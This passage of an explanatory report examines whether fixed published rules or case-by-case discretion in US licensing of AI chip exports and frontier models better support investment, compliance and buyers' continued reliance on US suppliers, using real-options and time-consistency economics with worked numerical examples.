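# Fixed rules or case-by-case discretion in licensing frontier AI chips and models: effects on investment, compliance and substitution

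## What is licensed, and how rules differ from discretion

Under a licensing regime for frontier AI, a firm needs official permission to export an advanced AI chip, or to train or release one of the most capable AI models. The United States has the most developed regime for chips, because American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design many of the chips that run AI. Since October 2022 it has required licences to send the most powerful chips to China. US officials have so far asked developers for early access to their models, but have not required them to get permission to train or release them.

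A government that requires licences must decide how to grant them. It can publish criteria that let applicants work out the decision in advance, or it can have officials judge each application on its merits. The difference matters to firms because they commit money long before they get a decision. A chip designer pays to develop a product for one market, and a cloud company pays for a data centre before it has the chips to fill it. The dispute is over which approach leads firms to invest, to comply in substance, and to keep buying from the licensing country when they could build a substitute.

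### Chips and models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter looks up its product on a published list, then checks the product's destination, recipient and intended use. For AI chips, the list relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that need a licence for many products. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes how BIS has extended its authority to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in Taiwan can fall under US rules.

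A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still rent time on one in another country, and for years BIS did not require a licence for this. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), attributes this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing capacity falls outside the export regulations. BIS restricted such rentals on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence under the new rule if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre supplying a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. About 570 chips rated at 21,000 TPP, somewhat above Nvidia's H200, would reach that figure.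 The requirement can also apply later, if a data centre that bought chips for other customers begins to serve such a company at that scale. BIS still licenses the movement of hardware, and treats the rental as a use of that hardware.

A government could require a licence to train an AI model, to release it, or to transfer its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The US has formally required a licence only for transferring weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced that requirement. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, applied it to closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS deleted the requirement in November 2026.

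Model release falls under a voluntary scheme. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Several leading developers had signed voluntary access agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a month before the order, as the accounting firm EY noted. Such review can still become de facto licensing if firms treat a legally optional step as a condition of release.

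The US government regulates AI training mostly by controlling chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as writing that its November 2026 rule would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American semiconductors. Chip licences can also set conditions on models. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), cloud companies that receive H200-class chips in China under licence may not pass model weights trained on them to users not disclosed in the licence without BIS authorisation.

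### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule's content is fixed before anyone acts. "A chip above this TPP needs a licence" is a rule, and an engineer can apply it using a data sheet. A standard sets the test in advance, but how it applies depends on the facts of each case. For example, an exporter's liability for a forbidden end use depends on whether it had "knowledge" of that use, and firms and officials can disagree afterwards about whether the warning signs amounted to knowledge. Under discretion, even the test is partly open because officials weigh whatever they think relevant, so the applicant cannot work out the outcome in advance.

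Real regulations mix rules, standards and discretion. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the H200 rule, the TPP ceiling is a rule, the demand for "rigorous" customer screening is a standard, and the final decision on each application is discretionary. It therefore helps to ask how much an applicant can work out alone under any given regulation.

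Under an outright ban, the applicant can predict the outcome because nobody can grant permission. US chip controls have mostly avoided bans, but H.R. 6875, a bill before Congress, would come close to one. It would forbid licences for certain chips to China and other named countries unless Congress approved each licence by joint resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

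A presumption of denial means that officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. According to the Congressional Research Service, some lawyers describe it as "effectively barring" exports, but BIS made clear in October 2023 that it still leaves room for approval. Case-by-case review has no such lean towards refusal, so BIS expected 100 more applications a year when it moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Officials can also approve a large volume of exports under case-by-case review. BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both on the Entity List, between November 2020 and April 2021.

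A licence exception lets exporters ship without applying for a licence if the export meets stated conditions. In October 2023 BIS created one for chips just below its main threshold, with a notification requirement, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) reported. Pre-approval applies to the buyer. Under the validated end-user programme, which dates from 2007, BIS vets a foreign buyer once, and exporters may then ship designated goods to it without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. BIS uses discretion when it vets the buyer, but the approval then works much like a rule until BIS withdraws it. An investor newsletter by Gayed (2026), *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reports that the November 2026 rule removed the data-centre version.

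A numerical threshold differs slightly from the other instruments because it determines which of them applies. A firm below the threshold may need no licence, while a firm above it may face a presumption of denial or an open-ended review. Calling a regime "rule-based" because it has a threshold can therefore mislead, since the threshold makes the boundary predictable but doesn't settle how firms above it will be treated.

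### Stringency and predictability

A licensing regime's stringency is how much it refuses or forbids, and its predictability is how well a firm can foresee its decisions. The two can move in opposite directions, though people often confuse them, partly because "strict rules" is such a common phrase.

Let p be the probability that a firm assigns to getting its licence. A stricter regime lowers p. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a presumption of denial gives a firm a 5% chance of a licence and case-by-case review gives it 50%. Moving from the first to the second raises the variance from 0.0475 to 0.25, about fivefold. The firm is better off but less certain of the outcome, so if its investment then changes, we cannot tell from that change alone which effect was responsible.

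Aggregate approval rates also measure something close to stringency, not predictability. A regime that grants half of all applications can be perfectly predictable if every applicant can tell in advance whether it will be approved. Measuring predictability requires knowing what firms expected before they applied.

The table gives one US example of each combination.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
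|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | H200-class chips for China, October 2023 to January 2026: exporters needed a licence and could expect refusal | Chip-design software for China, May to July 2025: BIS told firms that they needed licences, then dropped the requirement |
| **Lenient** | Cloud access to chips abroad, January 2009 to November 2026: BIS treated it as outside the export regulations | Pre-release model review from June 2026: taking part is voluntary, but a classified benchmark determines which models qualify |

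The software case shows why the top right-hand cell is difficult for a firm. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS withdrew the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing sales of rare earth magnets to American companies. No software company could have predicted the withdrawal from its own products or customers.

### Four kinds of regulatory uncertainty

"Regulatory uncertainty" covers several problems with different remedies. One is that applicants do not know the criteria. For example, the benchmark for models is classified. Similarly, when BIS let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD its MI308 chip in China in August 2025, the US government was to receive 15% of the proceeds, a condition that was not in the published review policy. Publishing the criteria removes this uncertainty, at least while officials follow them.

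A firm may also know the criteria but not how long a decision will take. The November 2026 rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days to obtain a licence. That deadline binds the applicant, but meeting it depends partly on how fast officials work. Delay can amount to refusal. Chinese authorities effectively killed Intel's bid for the chipmaker Tower by holding up their review. The remedy is a deadline that binds the reviewer, ideally with approval as the default if it passes without a decision.

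Even a clear and prompt approval can later be reversed. In September 2025 BIS revoked the pre-approved status of Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China, with effect from the end of that year. Published rules can be reversed too. On 13 May 2025, two days before the AI Diffusion Rule was to take effect, BIS announced that it would not enforce it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*), yet the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. A reversal can also affect past activity. Morrison Foerster warn that the November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already been serving Chinese companies remotely. Only protection for permissions already given, such as a fixed term or a clause exempting existing projects, deals with this risk.

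The last kind of uncertainty comes from a second government's veto. After Washington cleared the H20, China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the chip, and in September 2025 it effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The same month, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval. Those terms oblige Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics chips, a requirement that may conflict with US controls. Nothing BIS publishes can remove this uncertainty, and a firm with a valid US licence may still be unable to sell its chips in China.

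### Why US chip rules can change overnight

The legal basis for chip licensing is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS carries out through its Export Administration Regulations. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments, and then usually wait 30 days before the final version takes effect. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from those requirements and from the usual provisions for judicial review of agency action. Before the regulations are amended, the section requires only that the President notify one Senate committee and one House committee, with an explanation.

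The statute lets BIS put rules into force without prior public comment or a waiting period, whatever it calls them. The January 2026 H200 rule took effect the day it was published. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on a Monday, and it was in force by that Thursday, with a 60-day comment period to follow. CyberScoop attributes the lack of prior comment and delay to the label "interim final rule", but the January rule skipped the same steps as an ordinary "final rule".

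Court challenges are possible, but the firms most affected are unlikely to bring them. The Congressional Research Service observes that chip sellers may have little interest in suing over the 25% charge that accompanied the H200 policy, because the government could refuse the licences if a court struck down the charge.

All this suggests that published rules in US export control are easier to change than people familiar with other fields tend to assume. A firm can use a published threshold to determine what the rule is today, but it has very little procedural assurance that the rule will be the same next month. Although the legal change can happen overnight, the market may anticipate it because BIS takes time to prepare its controls. The Congressional Research Service notes that signs of a coming rule may give Chinese firms the chance to stockpile.

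### US regime changes, October 2022 to November 2026

The entries up to September 2025 draw mainly on the Congressional Research Service chronology. The entry on the May 2026 guidance draws on Tolomia's (2026) report in Quartz, and the other 2026 entries follow the official texts and Morrison Foerster.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China |
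| January 2023 | BIS adds Macau |
| October 2023 | BIS redraws the chip thresholds and extends the controls to all countries under a US arms embargo |
| October 2024 | BIS opens pre-approval to data centres |
| December 2024 | BIS controls high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 Chinese and China-linked entities to the Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Spring 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 in China |
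| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 and MI308 sales to China, with 15% of proceeds for the US government |
| September 2025 | BIS revokes pre-approval for Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China |
| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | BIS issues guidance that Chinese companies' units abroad need licences too |
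| June 2026 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary model review |
| November 2026 | BIS licenses chips for large-scale remote use, adds five countries and rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

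## How uncertain permission changes an investment decision

A firm that doesn't know whether it will get permission can invest anyway, give up, or wait for the answer. Economists call the right to invest later a real option because it resembles a financial option, which lets its holder buy a share at a set price but doesn't require it. Investing uses up the option, so a firm should invest today only if the project's profit exceeds the option's value. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, studied the best time to start an irreversible project. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the general theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The theory applies when a firm can delay the decision but can't get its money back after investing. Pindyck wrote in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending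 meets both conditions.

### A cluster that depends on a licence

Suppose a cloud company is deciding whether to build a cluster, a large group of AI chips linked to work as one machine. The cluster costs $100 million and can't be resold. The company needs a licence to serve its main customers. If the licence holds, the cluster is worth $150 million. If it doesn't, the company can serve only other customers, and the cluster is worth $40 million. The company puts the chance that the licence holds at 60%, and it will find out in a year. Its discount rate is 10%, so $1.10 received in a year is worth $1 today.

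Building today is worth, on average:

0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 40 − 100 = 6

If the company waits, it builds only if the licence holds. It then gains 50, a year late, with a 60% chance:

0.6 × (150 − 100) / 1.1 = 27.3

So the company should wait, even though the project is profitable on average. A manager who checked only whether expected income exceeded cost would build today and give up 21.3.

Let p be the chance that the licence holds. Building today is worth 150p + 40(1 − p) − 100, or 110p − 60, which is positive when p is above 54.5%. Waiting is worth 50p / 1.1, or about 45.5p. Building today beats waiting only when 64.5p exceeds 60, which requires p to be above about 93%. Between 54.5% and 93%, the company waits even though it would expect a profit from building today.

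| Chance that the licence holds | Value of building today | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −54.5 | 2.3 | Wait |
| 50% | −5.0 | 22.7 | Wait |
| 60% | 6.0 | 27.3 | Wait |
| 80% | 28.0 | 36.4 | Wait |
| 95% | 44.5 | 43.2 | Build |

The 5% and 50% rows use the same illustrative chances as the earlier comparison between a presumption of denial and case-by-case review. Raising the chance from 5% to 50% makes the opportunity ten times as valuable to the company, but the company builds nothing today in either case. A year later, half of such companies build at 50%, compared with one in twenty at 5%.

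Rodrik's *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries* (1989) examines a similar problem in countries liberalising their economies. A reform works only if businesses respond to it, but a sensible business waits to see whether the reform will last. Rodrik concluded that even moderate policy uncertainty can act as "a hefty tax on investment", and that a sensible reform can do damage if people doubt it will last. In the cluster example, the government would have to pay the company 21.3, more than a fifth of the cluster's cost, to get it to build today. A government that loosens chip controls to keep foreign buyers on its own country's hardware faces the problem Rodrik described, because it needs those buyers to invest under a policy they may expect to end.

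The example has a single answer that arrives on a fixed date. In the general theory, a project's income drifts and fluctuates continually, and the firm invests once the project's value reaches a certain multiple of its cost. That multiple is β / (β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − μ/σ² + √[(1/2 − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²]

and r is the discount rate, μ the expected growth of income and σ its volatility. Jeon (2024), in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment*, uses a discount rate of 8%, growth of 2% and volatility of 30%. With those numbers the firm waits until the project is worth about 2.6 times its cost. If volatility falls to 10%, the multiple falls to about 1.6.

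### Why the bad outcome matters most

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Ben Bernanke (1980) argues that a firm should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the expected loss from investing by mistake, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. For the cloud company, delay costs 4.5 if the licence holds, because a gain of 50 is worth only 45.5 when it comes a year late. The licence has a 60% chance of holding, so the expected cost of delay is 2.7. There is a 40% chance that building proves a mistake and loses 60, which makes the expected loss 24. This exceeds the expected cost of delay by 21.3, the same difference as before.

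Waiting protects the firm only against bad news, so in Bernanke's comparison only the possible bad outcomes affect its decision to wait, not the size of the gain if all goes well. Yishay Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, traces the name "bad news principle" to the 1983 version of Bernanke's paper. Bernanke showed that the principle holds even for investors who enjoy risk.

The principle holds exactly in Bernanke's model because waiting there adds a fixed amount to the construction cost. In the cluster example, waiting postpones the gain, so a larger gain makes waiting somewhat more expensive, but the bad outcome still matters far more. If the cluster were worth 200 with the licence instead of 150, the company would build today at any chance of a licence above 87%, down from 93%. Raising its value without the licence by the same 50, from 40 to 90, would lower the threshold to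 69%. A government that wants early investment would therefore do better to protect firms that have already built than to open a richer market. The protection would have to be generous, because at a 60% chance the company builds today only if it can recover about 93 of its 100 without the licence.

Waiting also helps only if the firm learns something from it. Bernanke notes that uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon has no effect on the decision to invest. If the cloud company could learn nothing by waiting, it would build today at 60%, because 6 is more than zero. A pending application therefore gives a firm a reason to wait, because an answer is coming. A firm that fears officials may revoke its licence at any time has less reason to wait, because it will probably know little more next year than now. The risk of revocation lowers the value of its projects, much as a stricter regime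 would, and makes some no longer worthwhile, but it gives the firm little reason to delay the rest.

Waiting can be better than building now even if the news is unreliable. Suppose the company expects only a hint within the year, such as an official's speech, that has a 60% chance of being right whichever way the decision goes. If the company builds after a favourable hint and drops the project after an unfavourable one, waiting is worth (0.36 × 50 − 0.16 × 60) / 1.1 = 7.6, which is still more than the 6 from building now.

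### The same approvals under a published rule

If officials would approve six of ten such companies under either system, the two systems are equally strict, but companies build sooner under published criteria. Under case-by-case review, each company sees a 60% chance of approval, so none builds today and six build a year later. Under published criteria, the six that qualify can work that out today and build at once, for a gain of 50 each. The other four can see that they don't qualify and spend nothing.

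First-year investment is 600 under the published rule and zero under case-by-case review. The companies' combined gain differs much less. It is 300 under the rule and 273 in today's money under review, a loss of about 9%. A large drop in first-year investment can therefore overstate what uncertainty costs firms, because most of the projects go ahead later. The loss depends heavily on how long officials take. If they took three years to decide, the combined gain would fall to 225, a quarter less than under the rule.

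This comparison favours the rule because it assumes that the rule picks the same six companies officials would pick if they had all the facts, and that companies trust the rule to last. Supporters of case-by-case review dispute the first assumption. The second may also fail. If a qualifying company thinks the rule has an 85% chance of surviving the year, that is below the 93% threshold, so the company will wait just as it would under case-by-case review. Companies have reason for such doubts because BIS can change its rules overnight.

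### A pause, then a boom

Most firms face a stream of investment opportunities rather than a single project. Stokey (2016, *Wait-and-see*) modelled a firm that receives new projects at a steady rate and can store both projects and cash. The government announces the date on which it will change the tax on the firm's revenue, but not the new rate. Stokey proved that the firm always stops investing for some period before that date, unless it already knows the new rate. Once the firm learns the rate, it carries out its stored projects in a burst, which is larger if the rate is low.

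In Stokey's numerical example, a 25% tax will change in six months, with a 55% chance of falling to 15% and a 45% chance of rising to 35%. The firm starts with only three quarters of the capital it would want in the long run at the existing rate, yet it invests nothing for the whole six months. The expected new rate is 24%, slightly below the existing one, so the pause comes from uncertainty rather than from an expected tax increase.

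Stokey also found that, in this example, knowing the new rate in advance would have brought the firm only a modest gain, and that the ability to store projects gave it about 91% of that gain. Stokey acknowledges that the model is stark, since investment across a whole economy never falls to zero. Still, because investment in the model pauses and then surges, researchers studying other industries have to follow firms long enough to see the rebound, or they will count postponed investment as lost.

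If the date of a policy change is unknown and the change is unlikely to come soon, the firm in Stokey's model doesn't hold back projects at all. This agrees with Bernanke's point about uncertainty that waiting will not resolve. A government may therefore cause a deeper pause in investment by announcing a review with a decision due in six months than by leaving the matter open for years.

### When uncertainty speeds investment up

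#### Rivals

The firm in Stokey's model can wait because its projects belong to it alone. If several investors could take up the same project immediately, they would race to be first and nobody would delay. Suppose rivals will win customers from the cloud company during a year's delay, so that a cluster it opens next year is worth 110 with the licence instead of 150. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 / 1.1 = 5.5, less than the 6 from building today, so the company builds today.

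This reversal requires strong competition. The company still prefers to wait if next year's cluster would be worth more than 111, so rivals would have to take almost four fifths of its gain of 50 before it would build today. If the chance that the licence holds were 80%, building today would be worth 28, and rivals would need to take only about 11.5 of the gain. Competition therefore does much more to hurry a firm that is confident its licence will hold. Jeon cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which uncertainty about when a discovery will come can delay investment even in a winner-takes-all research race.

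#### Long building times

A firm that waits for permission and then spends years building will enter the market late, so a long construction time raises the cost of waiting. The firm can instead start building before it has permission and hope to finish at about the time permission arrives. Jeon shows that a firm that can build instantly never invests while a regulation bars it from selling, but one that needs time to build may. If everyone knows that the ban will last no longer than construction, it doesn't affect the firm's decision.

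The best-known model of this kind is by Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange (1996). According to *Investment Lags* (Al-Foraih, Johnson and Duck, 2014), the firm in this model commits to a project today, pays when it is complete, and may abandon it later. Abandonment limits the firm's loss, while its potential gain has no ceiling, so greater uncertainty can make an early start more attractive. Jeon attributes this result to the option to abandon.

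In the cluster example, whether the company starts now or waits depends on when it has to pay. Suppose construction takes a year, so the licence decision arrives just as the cluster would open, and the cluster is then worth 150 with a licence and 40 without. If the company must pay the full 100 at the start, starting today is worth 106 / 1.1 − 100 = −3.6, while waiting for the decision and then building is worth 19.8. The company therefore still waits, despite the building time. But suppose it can pay 5 today to secure land and electricity, and the remaining 95 on completion. If the licence is refused, it walks away and loses only the 5. Starting today is now worth 0.6 × 55 / 1.1 − 5 = 25, while waiting and then building on the same terms is worth 24.5, so the company starts. If a company could pay in stages like this, uncertain permission would delay its purchase of the chips but not its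 preparation of the site.

Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, examined how construction time changes the effect of uncertainty, using figures typical of an electricity company that must meet uncertain demand. With a construction time of one year, more uncertainty made the company invest later and build a larger plant. With eight years, the company's plans were much less sensitive to uncertainty, and for plausible figures, more uncertainty led it to build slightly sooner and smaller. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked Bar-Ilan and Strange's model and found that, when construction takes long enough, more uncertainty increases investment up to a point and then reduces it.

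Eight years is exceptional, as Jeon cites a study by Koeva (2000) that put the average at about two years in most industries. Under the theory, a firm whose data centre takes about two years to build would still tend to delay investing unless it could put off most of its payments.

Jeon also found a case in which uncertain timing helps firms. Suppose permission is certain and will bring a gain of 50. If it arrives in exactly two years, the gain is worth 41.3 today. If it is equally likely to arrive at once or in four years, the average wait is the same but the gain is worth 42.1, because each further year of delay reduces the present value by less than the year before. The difference is small, and negligible once refusal is possible, but it means that a fixed waiting period is not always better for firms than an unpredictable one.

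#### Sudden changes and permissions that may expire

The general theory treats uncertainty as constant small movements, like those of a share price, which often doesn't fit policy. Tax rates, for example, tend to stay the same for many years and then jump, as Hassett and Metcalf (1994) pointed out in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*. When they modelled tax policy this way, tax uncertainty sped investment up, while price uncertainty slowed it down. Licensing changes in a similar way to taxes, since a chip threshold stays the same until BIS moves it.

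Whether a firm hurries or waits depends on what the permission covers. The cloud company needs its licence to remain valid after it has paid for the cluster, so the risk of losing the licence is a reason to wait. If officials controlled only the sale and did not regulate chips after delivery, the same risk would be a reason to buy quickly.

Suppose a buyer will need a cluster next year and can buy the chips today, while sales are still legal. If it buys now and the stored chips are worth 150 next year, its profit in today's money is 150 / 1.1 − 100 = 36.4. If it waits and sales are still legal, its profit is (150 − 100) / 1.1 = 45.5. The buyer therefore stockpiles if it sees more than a 20% chance of a ban. Chips lose value as they age, which weakens the motive to stockpile. If a year in storage reduced the cluster's value to 130, the buyer would stockpile only if the chance of a ban exceeded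 60%.

A rush of orders under an uncertain licensing regime may therefore reflect buyers' fear of losing access rather than confidence, and sales should drop afterwards while buyers use up their stocks. Buyers have less reason to rush if a rule also restricts how they use chips after delivery, as BIS's November 2026 rule does for some data centres.

### Substitutes that outlast the uncertainty

A buyer that fears refusal can also develop an alternative, for instance by adapting its software to another supplier's chips or paying a domestic firm to design one. Bernanke's paper describes a close parallel, in which a country that imports energy doesn't know how long a new cartel of energy exporters will last. Investors can build energy-using machines, which are very productive if the cartel collapses and poor if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which give the same middling return either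 way. At first investors expect the cartel to fail and keep building energy-using machines. As it survives and its future becomes harder to predict, they stop investing altogether. When it finally looks permanent, they put their accumulated resources into energy-saving machines, which they cannot convert back.

If an export control replaces the cartel, the model predicts that both kinds of investment will pause while buyers are unsure, and that investment in substitutes will surge once they conclude that the control is permanent. Bernanke also found that a pause is more likely, and lasts longer, when the returns are further apart. If the best return rose a thousandfold, the middling one a hundredfold and the worst tenfold, investors would probably pause, even though every machine had become more valuable. An AI boom could have the same effect if it widened the gap between having the best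 chips and not having them.

To put figures on the substitute, suppose it costs 20 to develop and is worth 60 if officials refuse permission, and nothing if they grant it. Suppose also that development takes so long that the buyer must begin before it has an answer. The substitute then pays if

60 × (1 − p) > 20

which means a chance of approval below two in three. At 60% the buyer expects a profit of 4 and goes ahead. The assumption about timing is important, because a substitute is an irreversible investment too. If the buyer could wait a year for the answer and lose nothing but time, it would begin today only if the chance of approval was below about 15%. Uncertainty pushes buyers into substitutes early only when a late start would leave them with nothing.

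Buyers have a stronger incentive to develop a substitute when refusal is certain. At p = 0, the same substitute brings a profit of 40 instead of 4, so buyers with less to gain from one will develop it as well. Suppose there are 100 buyers, and the value of a substitute to them after a refusal is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each would have to spend 20 to develop one before the licensing decision. The table compares a published rule, under which each buyer knows its own answer in advance, with case-by-case review, under which all 100 face the same chance of approval.

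| Share of buyers approved | Substitutes under a published rule | Substitutes under case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 48 | 67 |
| 60% | 32 | 50 |
| 75% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 |

At 60% approval, the rule leads 32 buyers to develop substitutes, all of them among the 40 who know they will be refused. Case-by-case review leads 50 to do so, including some who will be approved and will have wasted their money. When approval is very likely, the rule leads to more substitution than review, because the few buyers who know they will be refused still develop substitutes, while under review no buyer thinks the risk of refusal justifies spending 20. Discretion can therefore cause more or less substitution than rules, depending on the approval rate. The switch happens at 75% approval in this example, but the exact figure depends on how the buyers differ. Certain refusal for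 everyone produces more substitutes than any uncertain regime in the table.

Once a buyer has paid for a substitute, it cannot recover the 20 it spent, so that cost no longer affects its choices. Suppose keeping the substitute in working order costs a further 3. A buyer that already has one will keep it as long as 60 × (1 − p) exceeds 3, which holds while the chance of approval, p, is below 95%. A buyer without one will develop it only if that chance is below 67%. Between 67% and 95%, two buyers with the same prospects behave differently because one of them faced a lower chance of approval in the past. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has disappeared.

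Al-Foraih and colleagues found the same gap in a model of ordinary production, for a product that costs 1 per unit to make and a project that takes six years to build. The firm starts building when the price reaches 1.146 but, once producing, doesn't abandon the project until the price falls to 0.793. Experience may widen the gap, since a buyer will probably have improved its substitute after working with it for a few years.

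A regime's average approval rate is a poor guide to how much substitution it will cause, because of hysteresis. If the chance of approval stays at 75%, the buyer for whom a substitute is worth 60 never develops one. If the chance swings between 60% and 90% with the same average, the buyer develops the substitute the first time it falls to 60% and keeps the substitute when the chance returns to 90%.

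## The case for fixed, published rules

A buyer that has developed a substitute for a foreign chip may never return to the foreign supplier, so a government that wants to keep foreign customers has to convince them that they will still be allowed to buy in the future. Supporters of published rules argue that officials who judge each case on its merits can't give that assurance, even if every decision is sensible. They add that rules cost less to apply when there are many cases, treat applicants equally and leave less room for lobbying.

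### Promises a government will want to break

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977) showed that a government that always makes the best decision in the current situation can end up with worse results than one that follows a rule. Supporters of rules in economic policy had long lacked a good answer to the objection that a government with discretion could adopt any good policy anyway, so there seemed to be no point in binding it to a rule. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a paper on how central banks should act, dates the answer to 1977.

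One reason for fixed rules is that people act today on what they expect the government to do later. Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, and announces that it won't build levees there. If people build houses anyway, its best choice is then to protect them. People expect this, so they build. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society does best if everyone can copy it, but a government that allowed this would get fewer inventions. Governments therefore fix the length of a patent in advance.

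The same logic applies to the cloud company whose $100 million cluster is worth $150 million with a licence and $40 million without one. Suppose the government gains $20 million if the company builds the cluster with American chips. Once the company has paid, the government could gain another $5 million by withdrawing the licence, perhaps because that would keep a suspect customer off the machine, so it will withdraw it. The company foresees a $60 million loss and doesn't build. The government therefore misses out on $20 million because it kept the power to withdraw the licence, which would have gained it only $5 million.

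The company doesn't have to be certain that this will happen. If it thinks officials will be tempted to withdraw the licence half the time, it will give the licence a 50% chance of holding, which is below the 54.5% it needs even when it has nothing to learn by waiting. Kydland and Prescott likewise noted that their argument works even if people can only partly predict policy.

They set out the argument formally in a model with two periods. Firms make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does overall. The first decision depends on both policies, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and the second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government with discretion chooses π₂ when the second period arrives. By then x₁ is fixed, so the government's best choice satisfies

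(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself at the start would choose π₂ to satisfy

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, multiplied by what that decision is worth to society. For the cloud company, ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much the fear of losing its licence deters it from building. If that effect is zero, discretion does as well as a rule. The argument is therefore weak for a buyer that needs permission only once, such as one whose chips officials stop regulating after delivery, and strongest for a firm that needs permission for years after it invests.

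Better officials wouldn't solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott opposed discretion because it means choosing whatever is best at the time, not because they thought policymakers were "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to the oil industry of the 1970s. Supporters of taxing away the oil companies' "excessive" profits were right that the tax couldn't affect investments already made, but companies that expect such taxes will invest less in new oil. The 15% share of H20 proceeds that the US government negotiated in August 2025 raises the same problem. Nvidia had already designed the chip, and the charge couldn't change that, but it could make Nvidia less willing to design another chip for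 a market where it needs a licence.

Kydland and Prescott simulated officials who repeatedly adjusted a tax credit for investment. Each time, the officials chose the best credit assuming firms would keep investing as before, but firms changed their behaviour in response. In one run, the first two adjustments helped, but results got worse after the third and ended up clearly worse than if officials had never varied the credit. In another, the economy fluctuated more with every adjustment. Kydland and Prescott conceded that their models were "far from a tested theory", so the runs show only what can happen. Still, a regulator that changes a chip threshold each time firms adapt to the last one could cause a similar cycle.

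For a rule to solve the problem, firms have to believe the government will keep it. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone would notice if a policymaker broke them, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested Congress could legislate rules that take effect only after two years. Chip controls fall far short of this, because BIS can replace a published rule overnight. Anyone who uses their argument to support rules in chip licensing is therefore also arguing for a change in how BIS makes rules.

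### Deciding once or deciding every time

A second argument for rules is about cost, and it holds even if everyone trusts the government to keep its word. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) observed that rules usually cost more to create than standards, because officials must work out the answers in advance, but cost less to use, because the people affected and those who later judge their cases don't have to work out what a standard means. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same question comes up often.

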